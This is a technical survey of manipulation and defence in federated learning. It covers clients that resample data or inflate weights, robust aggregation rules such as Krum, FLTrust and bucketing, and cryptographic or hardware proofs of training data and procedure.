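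Other incentive schemes don't clearly solve this. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) lets clients choose only how much data to contribute. Its payoffs account for each client's class mix, but it doesn't model clients that change that mix. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) uses peer prediction, which rewards a client according to how its contribution compares with another's. It measures the gap between two clients' generalisation errors and allows for honest differences in their data. Such a comparison could penalise a client that trains on a misleading selection of data, but it would still have to distinguish that client from one whose data is naturally unusual.

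### Selfish clients, dictators and FedThief

Three other proposals give clients more elaborate ways to benefit, all relying mainly on altered updates. *Tackling Selfish Clients in Federated Learning* (Augello, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) studies clients that want better accuracy on their own data. *Power to the Clients* (Alipour and Amiri, 2025) studies "dictators" that erase everyone else's contribution. In *FedThief* (Zhang and Ye), attackers damage the global model while keeping a better one for themselves.

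| Client | What it sends | What it gains | What others lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish client | An update that enlarges its difference from the others | Higher accuracy on its own data, if few others do the same | Up to 36% in accuracy with one selfish client among 50 |
| Dictator | Its own gradient, minus the others' last contributions | 94% to 100% accuracy on its own two MNIST digits, compared with 66% to 96% in honest training | All accuracy on their own digits |
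| FedThief attackers, 40% of clients | Updates from existing poisoning attacks | A private model 2 to 17 points better than the damaged global model on CIFAR-10 | Global accuracy falls from 61% to between 39% and 54% |

A selfish client first trains normally to get its own update $u$. It then estimates the others' average update, $\hat u$, from the global model's last change, and sends

$$\hat u+\kappa N(u-\hat u)$$

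If the estimate is right, the server's average is $(1-\kappa)\hat u+\kappa u$, as if the client had a weight of $\kappa$. With $\kappa=1/N$ the client is honest, and with $\kappa=1$ it replaces the whole average, as Rance and Svoboda's attacker did. The client could get the same average without guessing what the others will send by overstating its dataset size. Among 50 equal clients, claiming 21 times as much data would give it a weight of 0.3.

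Augello and colleagues warn that multiplying a client's whole update can steer the model in the wrong direction, because it enlarges what the client shares with everyone else along with what is specific to that client. Their formula enlarges only the client-specific part.

In tests on CIFAR-10, 50 clients each held two classes, an extreme split that makes selfishness unusually rewarding. A single selfish client did better the higher it set $\kappa$. With two selfish clients, both gained only up to $\kappa=0.3$, and from 0.4 on training began to break down as each tried to cancel the other's influence. With three or more, the model didn't converge unless the server used a defence.

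The RFL-Self defence treats any update longer than the median as possibly selfish. It blends such an update with the coordinate-wise median of all updates until the result has the median length. With five selfish clients at $\kappa=0.3$, the other clients reached 60.84%, about the same as the 59.58% under the same rule without selfish clients. A client that claims extra data sends an update of ordinary length, so this check wouldn't detect it.

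A dictator needs even less information than a selfish client. It privately trains a model only on its own data. In each round, it uses the global model's last change to work out what the others contributed and subtracts that from its next update, so only the others' most recent contributions remain in the global model. Alipour and Amiri tested this with five clients that each held data from two classes and took part in every round.

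A dictator gains less than it appears to, because it ends up with almost the same model it could have trained alone. A model can easily reach high accuracy on two digits if it doesn't have to recognize the other eight. In a test on news articles, each client held a single category, so a model that gave every article the same label would score 100% for one client and 0% for the rest. A client that only wanted good predictions for its own data would have no reason to take part. Alipour and Amiri suggest other motives, such as a larger share of a reward that depends on each client's contribution.

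If all five clients act as dictators, each subtracts the contributions of the other four, so the server undoes far more than one round of progress. The loss then rises instead of falling, and training diverges. Limiting the length of updates stopped a single dictator but was less effective against several working together.

The attackers in *FedThief* use a different strategy because they don't need the global model to suit them. They train private models together on their own data and combine these with what they learn from the damaged global model. In the main tests, all clients had evenly mixed data, so they had no conflict over whose data the model should fit, and the attackers' only motive is to outperform the others.

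On CIFAR-10, the attackers would have had more accurate models if they had been honest. Under plain averaging, they reached about 50% accuracy by training on their own data alone. Taking part and using one of the stronger attacks raised this to 56% or 58%, depending on how many attackers there were, but the global model reached 61% without an attack. The attackers' private models also stayed below attack-free accuracy under the other five aggregation rules. Zhang and Ye don't test an honest client that combines a private model with an undamaged global one, which might do better still. The attack therefore makes sense only for a client that values its lead over competitors more than its own accuracy.

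Zhang and Ye also tested a version in which attackers change their data, but they do it with false labels. When 40% of clients gave each image the label of the neighbouring class, the global model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26%, compared with 49% for the attackers' private model. The private model doesn't depend on a particular attack, so a client could combine it with resampling instead of false labels. The private model's lead would probably be smaller, because correctly labelled data usually does less damage to the global model.

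## Detecting a shifted class mix and limiting its influence

A server can sometimes calculate the class mix a client trained on from the update it sends. The gradient of the output bias for class $c$, written $g_c$ here, is the model's average prediction for that class minus the class's share of the client's training data. Rearranging gives

$$q(c)=\bar s_c-g_c$$

In the ten-client example, a newly initialised model gives every class a probability of 0.10. The attacker's gradient is +0.09 for class 0 and −0.09 for class 1, so the server correctly calculates shares of $0.10-0.09=0.01$ and $0.10+0.09=0.19$. If the client sends a weight change $\Delta$ instead of a gradient, the server can still recover the gradient as $-\Delta/\eta$, provided the client took exactly one plain gradient step.

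### What breaks the estimate

Once training has begun, the server no longer knows $\bar s_c$, because the model's average prediction depends on the client's data. A server with some labelled images of its own can get round this. It measures $S_{yc}$, the average probability that the model gives to class $c$ on images of class $y$, and solves

$$g_c=\sum_y q(y)\,S_{yc}-q(c)$$

for all the shares at once. Take the earlier model that gives the true class 0.91 and each other class 0.01. The equation becomes $g_c=0.01-0.10\,q(c)$, and the attacker's gradient of 0.009 for class 0 again gives a share of 1%. A server that still assumed an average prediction of 0.10 would calculate 9.1% and see almost nothing wrong.

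The estimate becomes less precise as the model improves. An error of 0.001 in the gradient changes the estimated share by one percentage point when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.91, and by ten points when it gives the true class 0.991 and each other class 0.001.

Three common features of federated learning also interfere:

- With several local steps, the update combines gradients from different models, so dividing it by the step size no longer recovers a single gradient. Momentum and adaptive optimisers such as Adam cause the same problem.
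- Noise that clients add for privacy passes directly into the estimate, and an accurate model magnifies it as above.
- Secure aggregation shows the server only the total. In the ten-client example, the server could calculate that class 0 makes up 9.1% of the federation's data, but not which client caused the shortfall.

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested how well a server can count labels when it sees only an average of several clients' updates. Each client held four to eight sketches and took one gradient step. The server calculated a typical gradient for each class from public sketches, then looked for the counts that best fit the update. The server accounted for 87.5% of the labels with one client, but only 75% with five or ten, where guessing equal counts for all classes would have scored 80%. They attribute the poor fit to the clients' sketches, which were unusually hard and produced much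 larger gradients than the public ones.

### How accurate label inference is

Most work on estimating a client's class mix treats the estimation as a privacy attack by a curious server. *Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated clients instead of the gradient formula. To estimate how much data the target client holds, the server trains copies of the global model on datasets of different sizes until one produces a gradient about as long as the client's. It then creates many virtual clients of that size with known class mixes and records their accuracy on each class after every round. It trains a small network on these records to predict the class mix, then applies the network to the target client's models.

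The table compares this method with the best of the three earlier methods tested in the paper, which uses last-layer gradients. The errors are total variation distances in percentage points, which are half the L1 distances reported in the paper. An error of 4 means the estimate puts 4% of the client's data in the wrong classes. The skewed columns show results for the most uneven class mixes tested from a Dirichlet distribution.

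| Dataset | Nearly balanced, virtual clients | Nearly balanced, earlier method | Skewed, virtual clients | Skewed, earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| FER2013 (facial expressions) | – | – | 4.9 | 20.7 |
| AG-News | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 7.6 |

The results on nearly balanced data are less impressive than they look, because each class's count differed from an equal share by at most 10%, and a guess of equal shares would have been wrong by only about two points. Ma and colleagues also claim to beat the earlier methods on every measure, which the table contradicts. The virtual clients do well on the skewed data, which are a better test.

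In the ten-client example, the attacker's training mix differs from its original mix by nine points, so an estimate with an error of three to five points would often reveal the change. However, the simulated clients held 3,000 to 5,000 images each, compared with the attacker's 1,000, and did not repeat any. A model trained on 30 X-rays repeated twelve times probably learns the class less well than one trained on 360 different X-rays, so a method based on test accuracy may underestimate the class's effective share.

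Noise quickly removes this margin. With differential privacy, clients add random noise to their updates, and a smaller privacy budget $\varepsilon$ means more noise. Ma and colleagues report an error of 7.4 points at $\varepsilon=5$ and 13 points at $\varepsilon=1$. The main model's accuracy was 88.55% at $\varepsilon=40$, 85.66% at $\varepsilon=5$ and 50.46% at $\varepsilon=1$. Noise that lowers accuracy by about three points is therefore almost enough to hide a nine-point change.

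The method also needs labelled data resembling the clients' data, as well as models from the same client over many rounds. *Fed-Listing* (2026), a method for models that learn from graphs, likewise simulates training on auxiliary data and assumes that this data has a similar distribution to the clients' own. A server can meet such conditions more easily in a consortium of hospitals than among millions of phones.

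Using these estimates for security reduces privacy, because a hospital's class mix reveals how common each disease is there. Ma and colleagues give the example of an institution that uses this information to stockpile medicines and manipulate prices. The federation would also have to give up secure aggregation and strong noise, which prevent the server from making these estimates.

### Testing updates on reference data

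A server can instead test how each client's model behaves. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Fabricated Flips*, propose REFD, which runs every returned model on a reference dataset with equal numbers of each class. It calculates two values for client $i$:

$$B_i=\frac{1}{\mathrm{std}(A_i)},\qquad V_i=\text{average probability of the predicted class}$$

where $A_i$ lists how many reference images the model assigns to each class. The balance value $B_i$ is low if the model favours some classes, and the confidence value $V_i$ is low if it is unsure. If the standard deviation is zero, $B_i$ is set at one. REFD combines the values into a score,

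$$D_i=\frac{2B_iV_i}{B_i+V_i}$$

and removes a fixed number of clients with the lowest scores in each round.

The score depends almost entirely on balance when $A_i$ contains counts from a large reference set. If the standard deviation is 20 images and the confidence is 0.8, the score is 0.094. Halving the confidence lowers the score to 0.089, while doubling the standard deviation lowers it to 0.048.

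REFD was built to defend against attackers who have no data of their own and so use synthetic images with false labels. One version of the attack trains on images that are ambiguous to the global model. The other creates images that don't look like a chosen class, then labels all of them as that class. A penalty keeps the resulting updates from changing the model unusually far. Training on a single false label heavily biases a model, and the balance value measures this bias.

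With 20% of clients malicious and very uneven honest data, the global model reached over 70% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under REFD, compared with about 40% under Bulyan, the next best defence against this attack. On moderately uneven data, the model reached 82% without an attack. With REFD, accuracy was within two points of that under the version of the attack that favours one class, but about ten points lower under the version that uses ambiguous images. REFD was less effective than other defences against the Min-Max attack, which needn't bias the model's predictions much.

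These results don't show whether REFD keeps honest specialists. Suppose the reference set has 1,000 images in ten classes. A resampling client's model might assign 80 images to class 0, 120 to class 1 and 100 to each of the others, so the counts have a standard deviation of about 9. An honest client's model, trained on only two classes, might assign 300 images to each of those two and 50 to each of the others. Its counts have a standard deviation of 100, so REFD would remove the honest client first.

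Even with a perfect score, REFD would sometimes remove honest clients, because it removes the same number every round. In the experiments, the server picked ten of 100 clients per round, 20 of the 100 were malicious, and REFD always removed two. By chance, about 36% of rounds would contain fewer than two attackers, so REFD would remove at least one honest client. About 32% would contain more than two, so at least one attacker would remain. Huang and colleagues report the accuracy of the global model but not how many honest updates REFD rejected.

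Checking each class separately can exclude fewer specialist clients. *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives each class a risk value that is high when the global model recognises the class poorly. The server multiplies each client's accuracy on a class by that risk, adds up the results and keeps only the highest-scoring clients. A lung clinic would score well if the global model were weak on tuberculosis. However, an attacker would also score higher by oversampling a class with a high risk value.

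### A skewed mix is not evidence of an attack

Even an exact estimate of a client's class mix can't show whether the client resampled, because a general hospital that repeats its few tuberculosis images can train on the same mix as a lung clinic.

When attackers are rare, a detection test can flag more honest clients than malicious ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 clients are malicious, and a test detects 90% of attackers but wrongly flags 5% of honest clients. It flags about nine attackers and 50 honest clients, so only about 15% of the flagged clients are malicious. If the server excludes all of them, it loses about 50 honest clients whose unusual data may include most of the rare examples.

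Testing clients again helps only if the false alarms are random. If each honest client had an independent 5% chance of failing each test, requiring two failures in a row would flag about eight attackers and only two or three honest clients. But a lung clinic's data stays just as skewed from round to round, so the clinic will keep failing. Repeated tests can average out the noise in an estimate of skew, but they can't show whether the skew comes from manipulation.

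A larger share of alarms is correct in a small consortium. If one of ten organisations is malicious, the same test would flag 0.9 attackers and 0.45 honest clients on average, so two thirds of its alarms would be correct. But with so few clients, each false alarm removes a large part of the data.

A sudden change in one client's class mix is stronger evidence of an attack than a skewed mix, because a skewed mix may only mean that the client's data has always been unusual. To detect a change, the server must be able to recognise the client from round to round, which anonymous participation prevents, and the client must take part often. This check misses an attacker that resamples from the first round. An attacker can also avoid detection by changing its mix slowly, for instance by dropping one class-0 image per round for 90 rounds. Comparing each estimate of the mix with the client's earliest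 ones would eventually reveal this, but would also flag a hospital that opens a new ward or sees more pneumonia in winter.

If clients declare their class mix, the server can compare it with an estimate of the mix they trained on. This distinguishes some honest clients with unusual data from clients that resample. A lung clinic that declares 60% tuberculosis and trains on 60% passes, while a general hospital that declares 5% and trains on 60% fails. But the hospital can pass by declaring 60%, so the comparison catches a resampling client only if it declares its original mix. Honest clients with hard examples could fail, because hard examples distort the estimate.

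### Krum, trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLTrust

Robust aggregation limits the effect of unusual updates whatever their cause, so it doesn't require judging each client's intentions. How this affects an honest client with specialized data depends on what the aggregation rule treats as unusual.

Krum uses one client's update as the global update and discards the rest. With $n$ clients, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours. In the ten-client example, Krum would probably pick one of the nine honest updates, because they lie close together, and discard the other eight along with the attacker's.

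With the three hospitals, Krum can't allow for even one attacker, because $3-1-2$ leaves no neighbours to compare. If the server assumes no attackers, each hospital has one neighbour. If the class mixes stand in for the updates, the squared distance is 0.155 between Hospitals A and B, 0.38 between B and C, and 0.665 between A and C. Krum would always choose A or B, so the lung clinic would never contribute.

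To compute a trimmed mean, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter, drops an equal number of the largest and smallest, and averages the rest. In the ten-client example, the nine honest gradients for the class-0 bias are zero at the start, and the attacker's is +0.09. Dropping one value from each end removes the attacker's gradient and leaves an average of zero.

The trimmed mean treats an honest clinic in the same way. Suppose nine of ten equal hospitals have 5% tuberculosis images and the tenth, a lung clinic, has 60%, so the overall share is 10.5%. If the clients train only the model's output biases, the average prediction is the same at every client, and the trimmed mean always drops the clinic's gradient for the tuberculosis bias. Training settles at a predicted tuberculosis share of 5% instead of 10.5%, which lowers the log-odds of tuberculosis by 0.80. In the earlier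 three-hospital example, a malicious lung clinic could lower them by slightly less, 0.76, by replacing all its tuberculosis images.

FoolsGold lowers the weight of clients whose updates are too similar, on the assumption that one attacker controls them. It adds up each client's updates over the rounds and compares the totals by cosine similarity. A single lung clinic keeps its weight because its updates are unlike anyone else's, but two clinics with similar patients may both lose weight. FoolsGold could even help the attacker in the ten-client example. The nine honest clients have the same class mix and resemble one another more than they resemble the attacker, so they would lose more weight. The rule works better against a coordinated group that resamples to the same mix, although Huang and colleagues note that attackers can evade it by adding a little noise to their updates.

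FLTrust compares clients with the server instead of with one another. The server holds a small, clean root dataset and proceeds as follows in each round:

1. It trains the global model on the root dataset to get a reference update $u_0$.
2. It gives each client a trust score, $\max(0,\cos(u_k,u_0))$, which is zero if the client's update points away from the reference.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of $u_0$.
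4. It averages the rescaled updates, with the trust scores as weights.

FLTrust ignores reported dataset sizes, so a client gains nothing by inflating its count, and the rescaling cancels any enlargement of the update. FLTrust has less effect on resampling. If the class gradients have equal length and are perpendicular to one another, the trust score equals the cosine similarity between the client's class mix and the root dataset's. With a balanced root dataset, the attacker in the ten-client example gets 0.93, and an honest client whose data is split evenly between two classes gets 0.45.

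If the root dataset has the same class mix as the three hospitals combined, Hospitals A, B and C get scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.53. Hospital C, the lung clinic, then has a 22% share of the update, compared with a third if all clients counted equally and 10% when the server weights clients by dataset size. Real class gradients often point in opposing directions, which can lower a specialist's score much further.

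Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust with the ten clients and two attacks, relabelled circles and a trigger, from their experiments with plain averaging. The clients' class mixes were uneven, and the root dataset had 100 sketches from each of ten classes. The table compares FLTrust with plain averaging.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Their weight, plain averaging | Their weight, FLTrust | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, FLTrust |
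|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled circles | 3 | 34.3% | 19.0% | 12.6% | 0.8% |
| Trigger | 3 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| Trigger | 5 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| Trigger | 10 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

Without an attack, accuracy stayed at about 97.6%, so FLTrust didn't noticeably harm the model despite the clients' differences. But the model was accurate from the start, and each client held at least seven of the ten classes. Clients with only one or two classes each would be a harder test.

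The trust scores suggest that resampling would be hard to detect. Honest clients averaged 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious clients 0.16 to 0.29. In the tests that included honest clients, malicious clients scored highest when they had relabelled the circles but held few of them, so most of their data was still correct. A client whose labels are all correct would probably score higher still. No client got a score of zero.

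### How honest differences defeat robust rules

A rule that picks a typical update works poorly when no client is typical. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example in which an odd number of honest clients alternately hold the values −1 and +1. The average is close to zero, but Krum and the median always return −1 or +1.

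They measured the effect on MNIST. One test had 20 clients, all honest, with each digit rarer than the one before. Another had 25 clients, five of which carried out a mimic attack, in which they copied one honest client's update. The table gives test accuracy in percent when the clients' data differed. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates. Centred clipping starts from a guess of the average and limits how far any update can pull away from it.

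| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, with buckets | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, with buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.75 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

An accuracy of 80% to 90% without attackers means the model had learned only the two or three most common digits, because the rules had discarded the clients that held the other digits. On evenly mixed data, the same rules all reached at least 97.7% accuracy.

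The mimic attack is close to resampling. If five clients copy a sixth, the sixth client's data counts six times, as if someone had duplicated it. A client that resamples its own images to match a lung clinic's class mix has a similar but less exact effect. Every message in the mimic attack is one an honest client sent, so no check on individual updates can reject it for its content. Plain averaging withstood the attack better than any of the robust rules without buckets.

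Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups, and applies the robust rule to the group averages. A lung clinic's update looks less unusual when it is averaged with a general hospital's. With groups of $s$ clients, the expected squared differences between honest averages shrink by a factor of $s$, but one attacker contaminates its whole group's average. If one of ten clients is malicious, pairing the clients gives five averages, one of them contaminated, so the contaminated share rises from 10% to 20%.

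*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that buckets reduce differences only on average. In some rounds, the shuffle groups similar clients together, so the differences remain as large as before and an attacker can do the most damage.

No aggregation rule can fully solve the problem. Suppose nine clients send the same update and a tenth sends one at a distance $d$ from it. If the tenth client is malicious, the server should use the nine clients' update. If it is honest, the server should use the average of all ten, which is $d/10$ away. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so the best it can do is choose the midpoint, which is off by $d/20$ either way.

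Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Let $\delta$ be the malicious fraction of clients and $\zeta^2$ the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any algorithm, there are cases in which the squared gradient norm, which is zero at the true optimum, is at least on the order of $\delta\zeta^2$ at the final model, however long training lasts.

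If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data, all honest gradients shrink to zero at the same optimum. The honest clients therefore increasingly agree towards the end of training, and an attacker that sends arbitrary updates stands out. A resampling client doesn't stand out, because its gradients shrink too, but by then its resampling has little effect.

### When plain averaging is better

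A robust rule can leave a larger error than plain averaging when the attack is weak. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, prove this for attackers that train normally on data with false labels. In their proof, $\xi$ is the largest distance between any honest client's gradient and the average honest gradient, and $A$ is the largest such distance for any poisoned client. Plain averaging leaves an error on the order of $\delta^2A^2$, because the attackers hold a share $\delta$ of the weight and their gradients lie at most $A$ from the honest average. A robust rule leaves an error that grows with $\xi$, because it may discard honest clients.

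The table below compares the errors when honest clients differ so much that $A$ is at most of order $\xi$. Its last two columns are in units of $\xi^2$ and omit constant factors, which can differ between rules. FABA discards the updates furthest from the average.

| Rule | Error | 10% malicious | 30% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $\delta^2\xi^2$ | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ | 0.016 | 0.56 |
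| FABA | $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-3\delta)^2$ | 0.020 | 9 |
| Centred clipping | $\delta\xi^2$ | 0.1 | 0.3 |

No rule can do better than the order of $\delta^2\xi^2$ in this setting. This limit is compatible with the limit of $\delta\zeta^2$ because $\xi$ describes the most unusual honest client, while $\zeta$ describes the average one. If only a fraction $\delta$ of honest clients lie at the distance $\xi$ and the rest are close to the average, $\zeta^2$ is about $\delta\xi^2$, so the two limits agree.

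The experiments had ten clients, one of them poisoned. When each client held a single class, plain averaging was the most accurate aggregation rule, both for a linear classifier on MNIST and for neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean failed on the neural networks. When the data was evenly mixed, plain averaging was clearly the worst rule for the linear classifier but about as good as the others for the neural networks. On moderately uneven data, FABA and a defence designed against label flipping did best for the linear classifier.

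The one-class test is an extreme case. The poisoned client held all the examples of its class, so once it changed their labels, no client trained on that class correctly, and no rule could have repaired that. The comparison mainly shows how many of the nine remaining classes each rule preserved.

Peng and colleagues studied false labels, but their bound for plain averaging also covers resampling, since it only requires the malicious gradients to stay within a distance $A$ of the honest average. Suppose each class looks the same on all clients, and for each class at least one honest client holds only that class. Any resampled gradient is then an average of gradients that honest clients send, so it is no further from the honest average than the most distant of them, and $A$ is at most $\xi$. In the ten-client example, by contrast, the honest clients are nearly identical and $\xi$ is close to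 zero, so a robust rule would remove most of the attack with little downside.

The choice of rule therefore depends on how much the honest clients differ, which the server may not know. Published comparisons are of limited help. Li and colleagues found that existing rules resisted label flipping on evenly mixed data but failed on skewed data. Raj P V and colleagues complain that studies use datasets, data splits and attacks too different for a fair comparison.

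### Limits on update length and client weight

Norm clipping shortens any update $u$ that is longer than a limit $\tau$ and leaves its direction unchanged:

$$u\cdot\min\Bigl(1,\frac{\tau}{\|u\|}\Bigr)$$

Clipping updates to a maximum length $\tau$ is effective against clients that multiply their updates. If honest updates have a length close to $\tau$ and a client multiplies its own by ten, clipping brings it back to about its original length. Clipping usually doesn't affect a client that only resamples, because the client's gradient can't be longer than the longest gradient of its own examples.

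Clipping can harm honest clients whose data the model fits poorly, since their gradients are long. In the earlier example with four clients and a single parameter, the gradients at the honest optimum of 5/4 were 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5. If the server clips at 2.5, it shortens only client 3's gradient, and training settles at 0.92. When client 1 tripled its gradient, the optimum moved to 0.94. A badly chosen limit can therefore harm an honest outlier as much as the attack it is meant to prevent. Centred clipping measures length from an estimate of the average update instead of from zero. It did well in the MNIST tests above, but it also needs a suitable limit.

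Clipping doesn't affect a client that inflates its dataset size. The server can't check reported sizes, as Shi and colleagues stress, so Portnoy and colleagues proposed capping large ones before aggregation.

Suppose the server in the ten-client example counts at most 1,000 examples per client. The attacker still claims 10,000, but the cap lowers its weight from 53% to 10%, the same as before it inflated its dataset. For an ideal classifier, the shift in log-odds shrinks from −1.03 to −0.18. The cap removes all the influence the attacker gained from the false count, but it doesn't reduce what the attacker gained by resampling.

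A cap also changes the class mix when every client is honest. If the server counts at most 300 examples from each of the three hospitals, Hospital A's weight falls from 60% to 43%, and the lung clinic's rises from 10% to 14%. The share of tuberculosis images in the weighted mix rises from 12% to 15%.

The server can cap each client's weight instead of its example count. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) combines such a cap with a limit on gradient length. If at most $b$ of $n$ clients are malicious, no client may have more than $1/(n-b)$ of the weight. With ten clients and $b=4$, the cap is one sixth. If the client with the inflated count reaches this cap and the other nine share the rest equally, the federation has 8.5% class 0 and 11.5% class 1, a shift in log-odds of −0.30. The server can apply this cap without knowing a plausible dataset size,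 but it is looser here than the limit of 1,000 examples.

Both caps work only if each participant registers as a single client. An attacker that registers ten clients, each claiming 1,000 examples, stays within the limit of 1,000 and again has 10,000 of the federation's 19,000 examples. A consortium can prevent this by checking who its members are. A service that lets any phone join has to make false registrations difficult, or the cap won't limit an attacker's weight.

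## Verifying data and sampling, and correcting the class balance

If a server can't tell from an update how a client chose its data, it can ask the client for proof. The client has four claims to prove, and proving one doesn't establish the others.

| Claim | What a proof rules out | What the client can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The data have the stated class mix | False class counts | Train on different data |
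| The client trained on those data with the agreed program | Invented or enlarged updates, secret loss weights | Choose which examples go into each batch |
| The client drew its batches at random | Sorted batches, repeated use of a few stored examples | Drop, copy or alter examples beforehand |
| The data are genuine and complete | Dropped, copied, altered or falsely labelled examples | Train on other data or choose its batches |

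Proofs of training, random sampling and completeness together establish that $r(y)=1$ for every class, so the client's effective class mix equals its original one. Adding a proof of class mix establishes what that mix is.

Most of these proofs start with a commitment, a short string that the client calculates from its data and a secret random number. The string doesn't reveal the data, but if the client later swaps in other data, the new data won't match the string.

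### Proving the class mix

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) shows how a company can prove that its training data contain, say, a required share of women. The same calculation would work for class labels. Suppose Hospital A wants to prove that it has 30 tuberculosis images. It writes a 1 for each of them and a 0 for every other image, then splits each number into two random-looking parts that add up to it modulo 1,000. One server gets the first parts and another gets the second. Neither can read the labels, but each can add up its own parts. The totals might be 712 and 318, which add up to 30 modulo 1,000. The servers compare this hidden sum with the required value and report only whether the data pass.

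The servers then train the model on the same hidden data, so the company can't prove the mix of one dataset and train on another. The method assumes that both servers follow the protocol and don't share what they receive. If the company ran this protocol directly with the verifier, it could flip its part of the final yes-or-no result.

Checking the ratio needed only 0.01 GB of traffic. In three tests, training took 18 to 35 minutes and required 229 to 1,438 GB of traffic, even though the networks had only three layers. Duddu, Das and colleagues didn't test federated learning, where the servers would have to repeat a client's local training for every round they checked.

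They also tried a check that needs less computation, where a classifier estimates the ratio from the finished model's first layer. At a false acceptance rate of 5%, it accepted every honest model trained on census data about all men or all women, but just 13% of honest models when about half the people were women. Companies that fail can appeal to the more computationally intensive check, but most honest companies with balanced data would need to do so.

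Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues (2023) designed *HOLMES* for organisations that jointly train a model without showing each other their data. Each organisation loads its data before the others reveal which tests they want to run, so it can't adjust the data to pass. It then proves its test results to each of the others using zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A further check confirms that training uses the data that was tested.

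For simple tests, *HOLMES* was more than ten times as fast as three alternatives. Tests on combinations of attributes are harder, since five attributes with ten values each have 100,000 combinations, so *HOLMES* compresses the table of counts before testing it. A federation would need tests on combinations to detect a client that drops smiling women from its data while keeping the overall share of smiles constant.

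Keeping the tests secret until the data are loaded offers little protection against resampling, because an attacker can guess that the other organisations will check class shares. *HOLMES* also runs all training inside the joint calculation. This prevents an organisation from choosing its own batches but replaces federated learning instead of verifying it.

### Proving the training

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the prover publishes commitments to a dataset $D$ and a model $M$, then proves that a stated algorithm produced $M$ from $D$ without revealing $D$ or $M$. *ZKBoost* (2026) defines such a proof for XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. A federated client would also have to prove that it started from the current global model.

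Such proofs take a lot of computation. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier system that needed 72 seconds for one pass over 262,144 records, even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers.

*OPFL*, by Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), reduces the cost by checking only a random sample of training steps:

1. Before training, each client commits to its training inputs in the order in which it will use them.
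2. It commits to every gradient before it learns which ones a committee will audit.
3. For an audited gradient, it splits the input among the committee members, who repeat the calculation without seeing the data.
4. The committee rejects the gradient if it differs too much from the repeated one, and the client loses a deposit.

The two gradients never match exactly because the committee's hidden calculation rounds numbers differently from the client's graphics card. Su and colleagues measured these differences over 100 honest steps and set the limits somewhat above them. They then tested reversed, reused and enlarged gradients, as well as gradients computed with false labels, on three models, auditing every gradient. No attack both passed the check and had its intended effect, and the check rejected no honest gradients.

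The table shows how the audit rate affects overhead and detection. It covers 5,000 gradients from five clients for a small image network with 61,700 parameters. The last two columns assume that every audit of an altered gradient detects the change.

| Method | Time in seconds | Chance of catching a client that alters 100 gradients | Average number accepted before the first detection |
|---|---|---|---|
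| Zero-knowledge proofs, faster version | 12,190 | 100% | 0 |
| Committee repeats every step | 1,920 | 100% | 0 |
| Committee audits 10% | 192 | Over 99.9% | 9 |
| Committee audits 5% | 96 | 99.4% | 19 |
| Committee audits 1% | 19 | 63% | 99 |

Su and colleagues extrapolated the time for zero-knowledge proofs from another paper that used different hardware, and all the times exclude communication time. The workload is also small, since each gradient used one image. In McMahan and colleagues' example, a client took 300 steps per round, so five such clients would reach 5,000 steps in less than four rounds.

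*OPFL* would probably detect secret loss weights. With one image per batch, a weight of five multiplies that image's gradient by five, an enlargement that Su and colleagues tested. But a client can get much the same effect by listing the image five times in its committed sequence, and it would still pass every audit. Su and colleagues state that their method doesn't stop a client that trains correctly on poisoned data.

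Trusted hardware can produce a proof with less computation. It runs a program in a sealed part of the processor, called an enclave, which the computer's owner can't read or alter. The enclave can sign a statement about what it computed, using a key that the owner doesn't have. In *Laminator*, one enclave signs a dataset's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, along with the share of each class or group in the data. Another trains the model and signs the hashes of the dataset, the training settings and the trained model. If the dataset hashes match, the two statements together prove that the model was trained on data with the stated mix.

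The signature also covers the program that ran in the enclave, so a client couldn't secretly replace the code that draws its batches. The extra work is hashing the inputs and outputs and signing the result, which Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues expect to take little time compared with training. They used models with up to 14.7 million parameters, far more than the network in the *OPFL* cost comparison, but they didn't test a federation.

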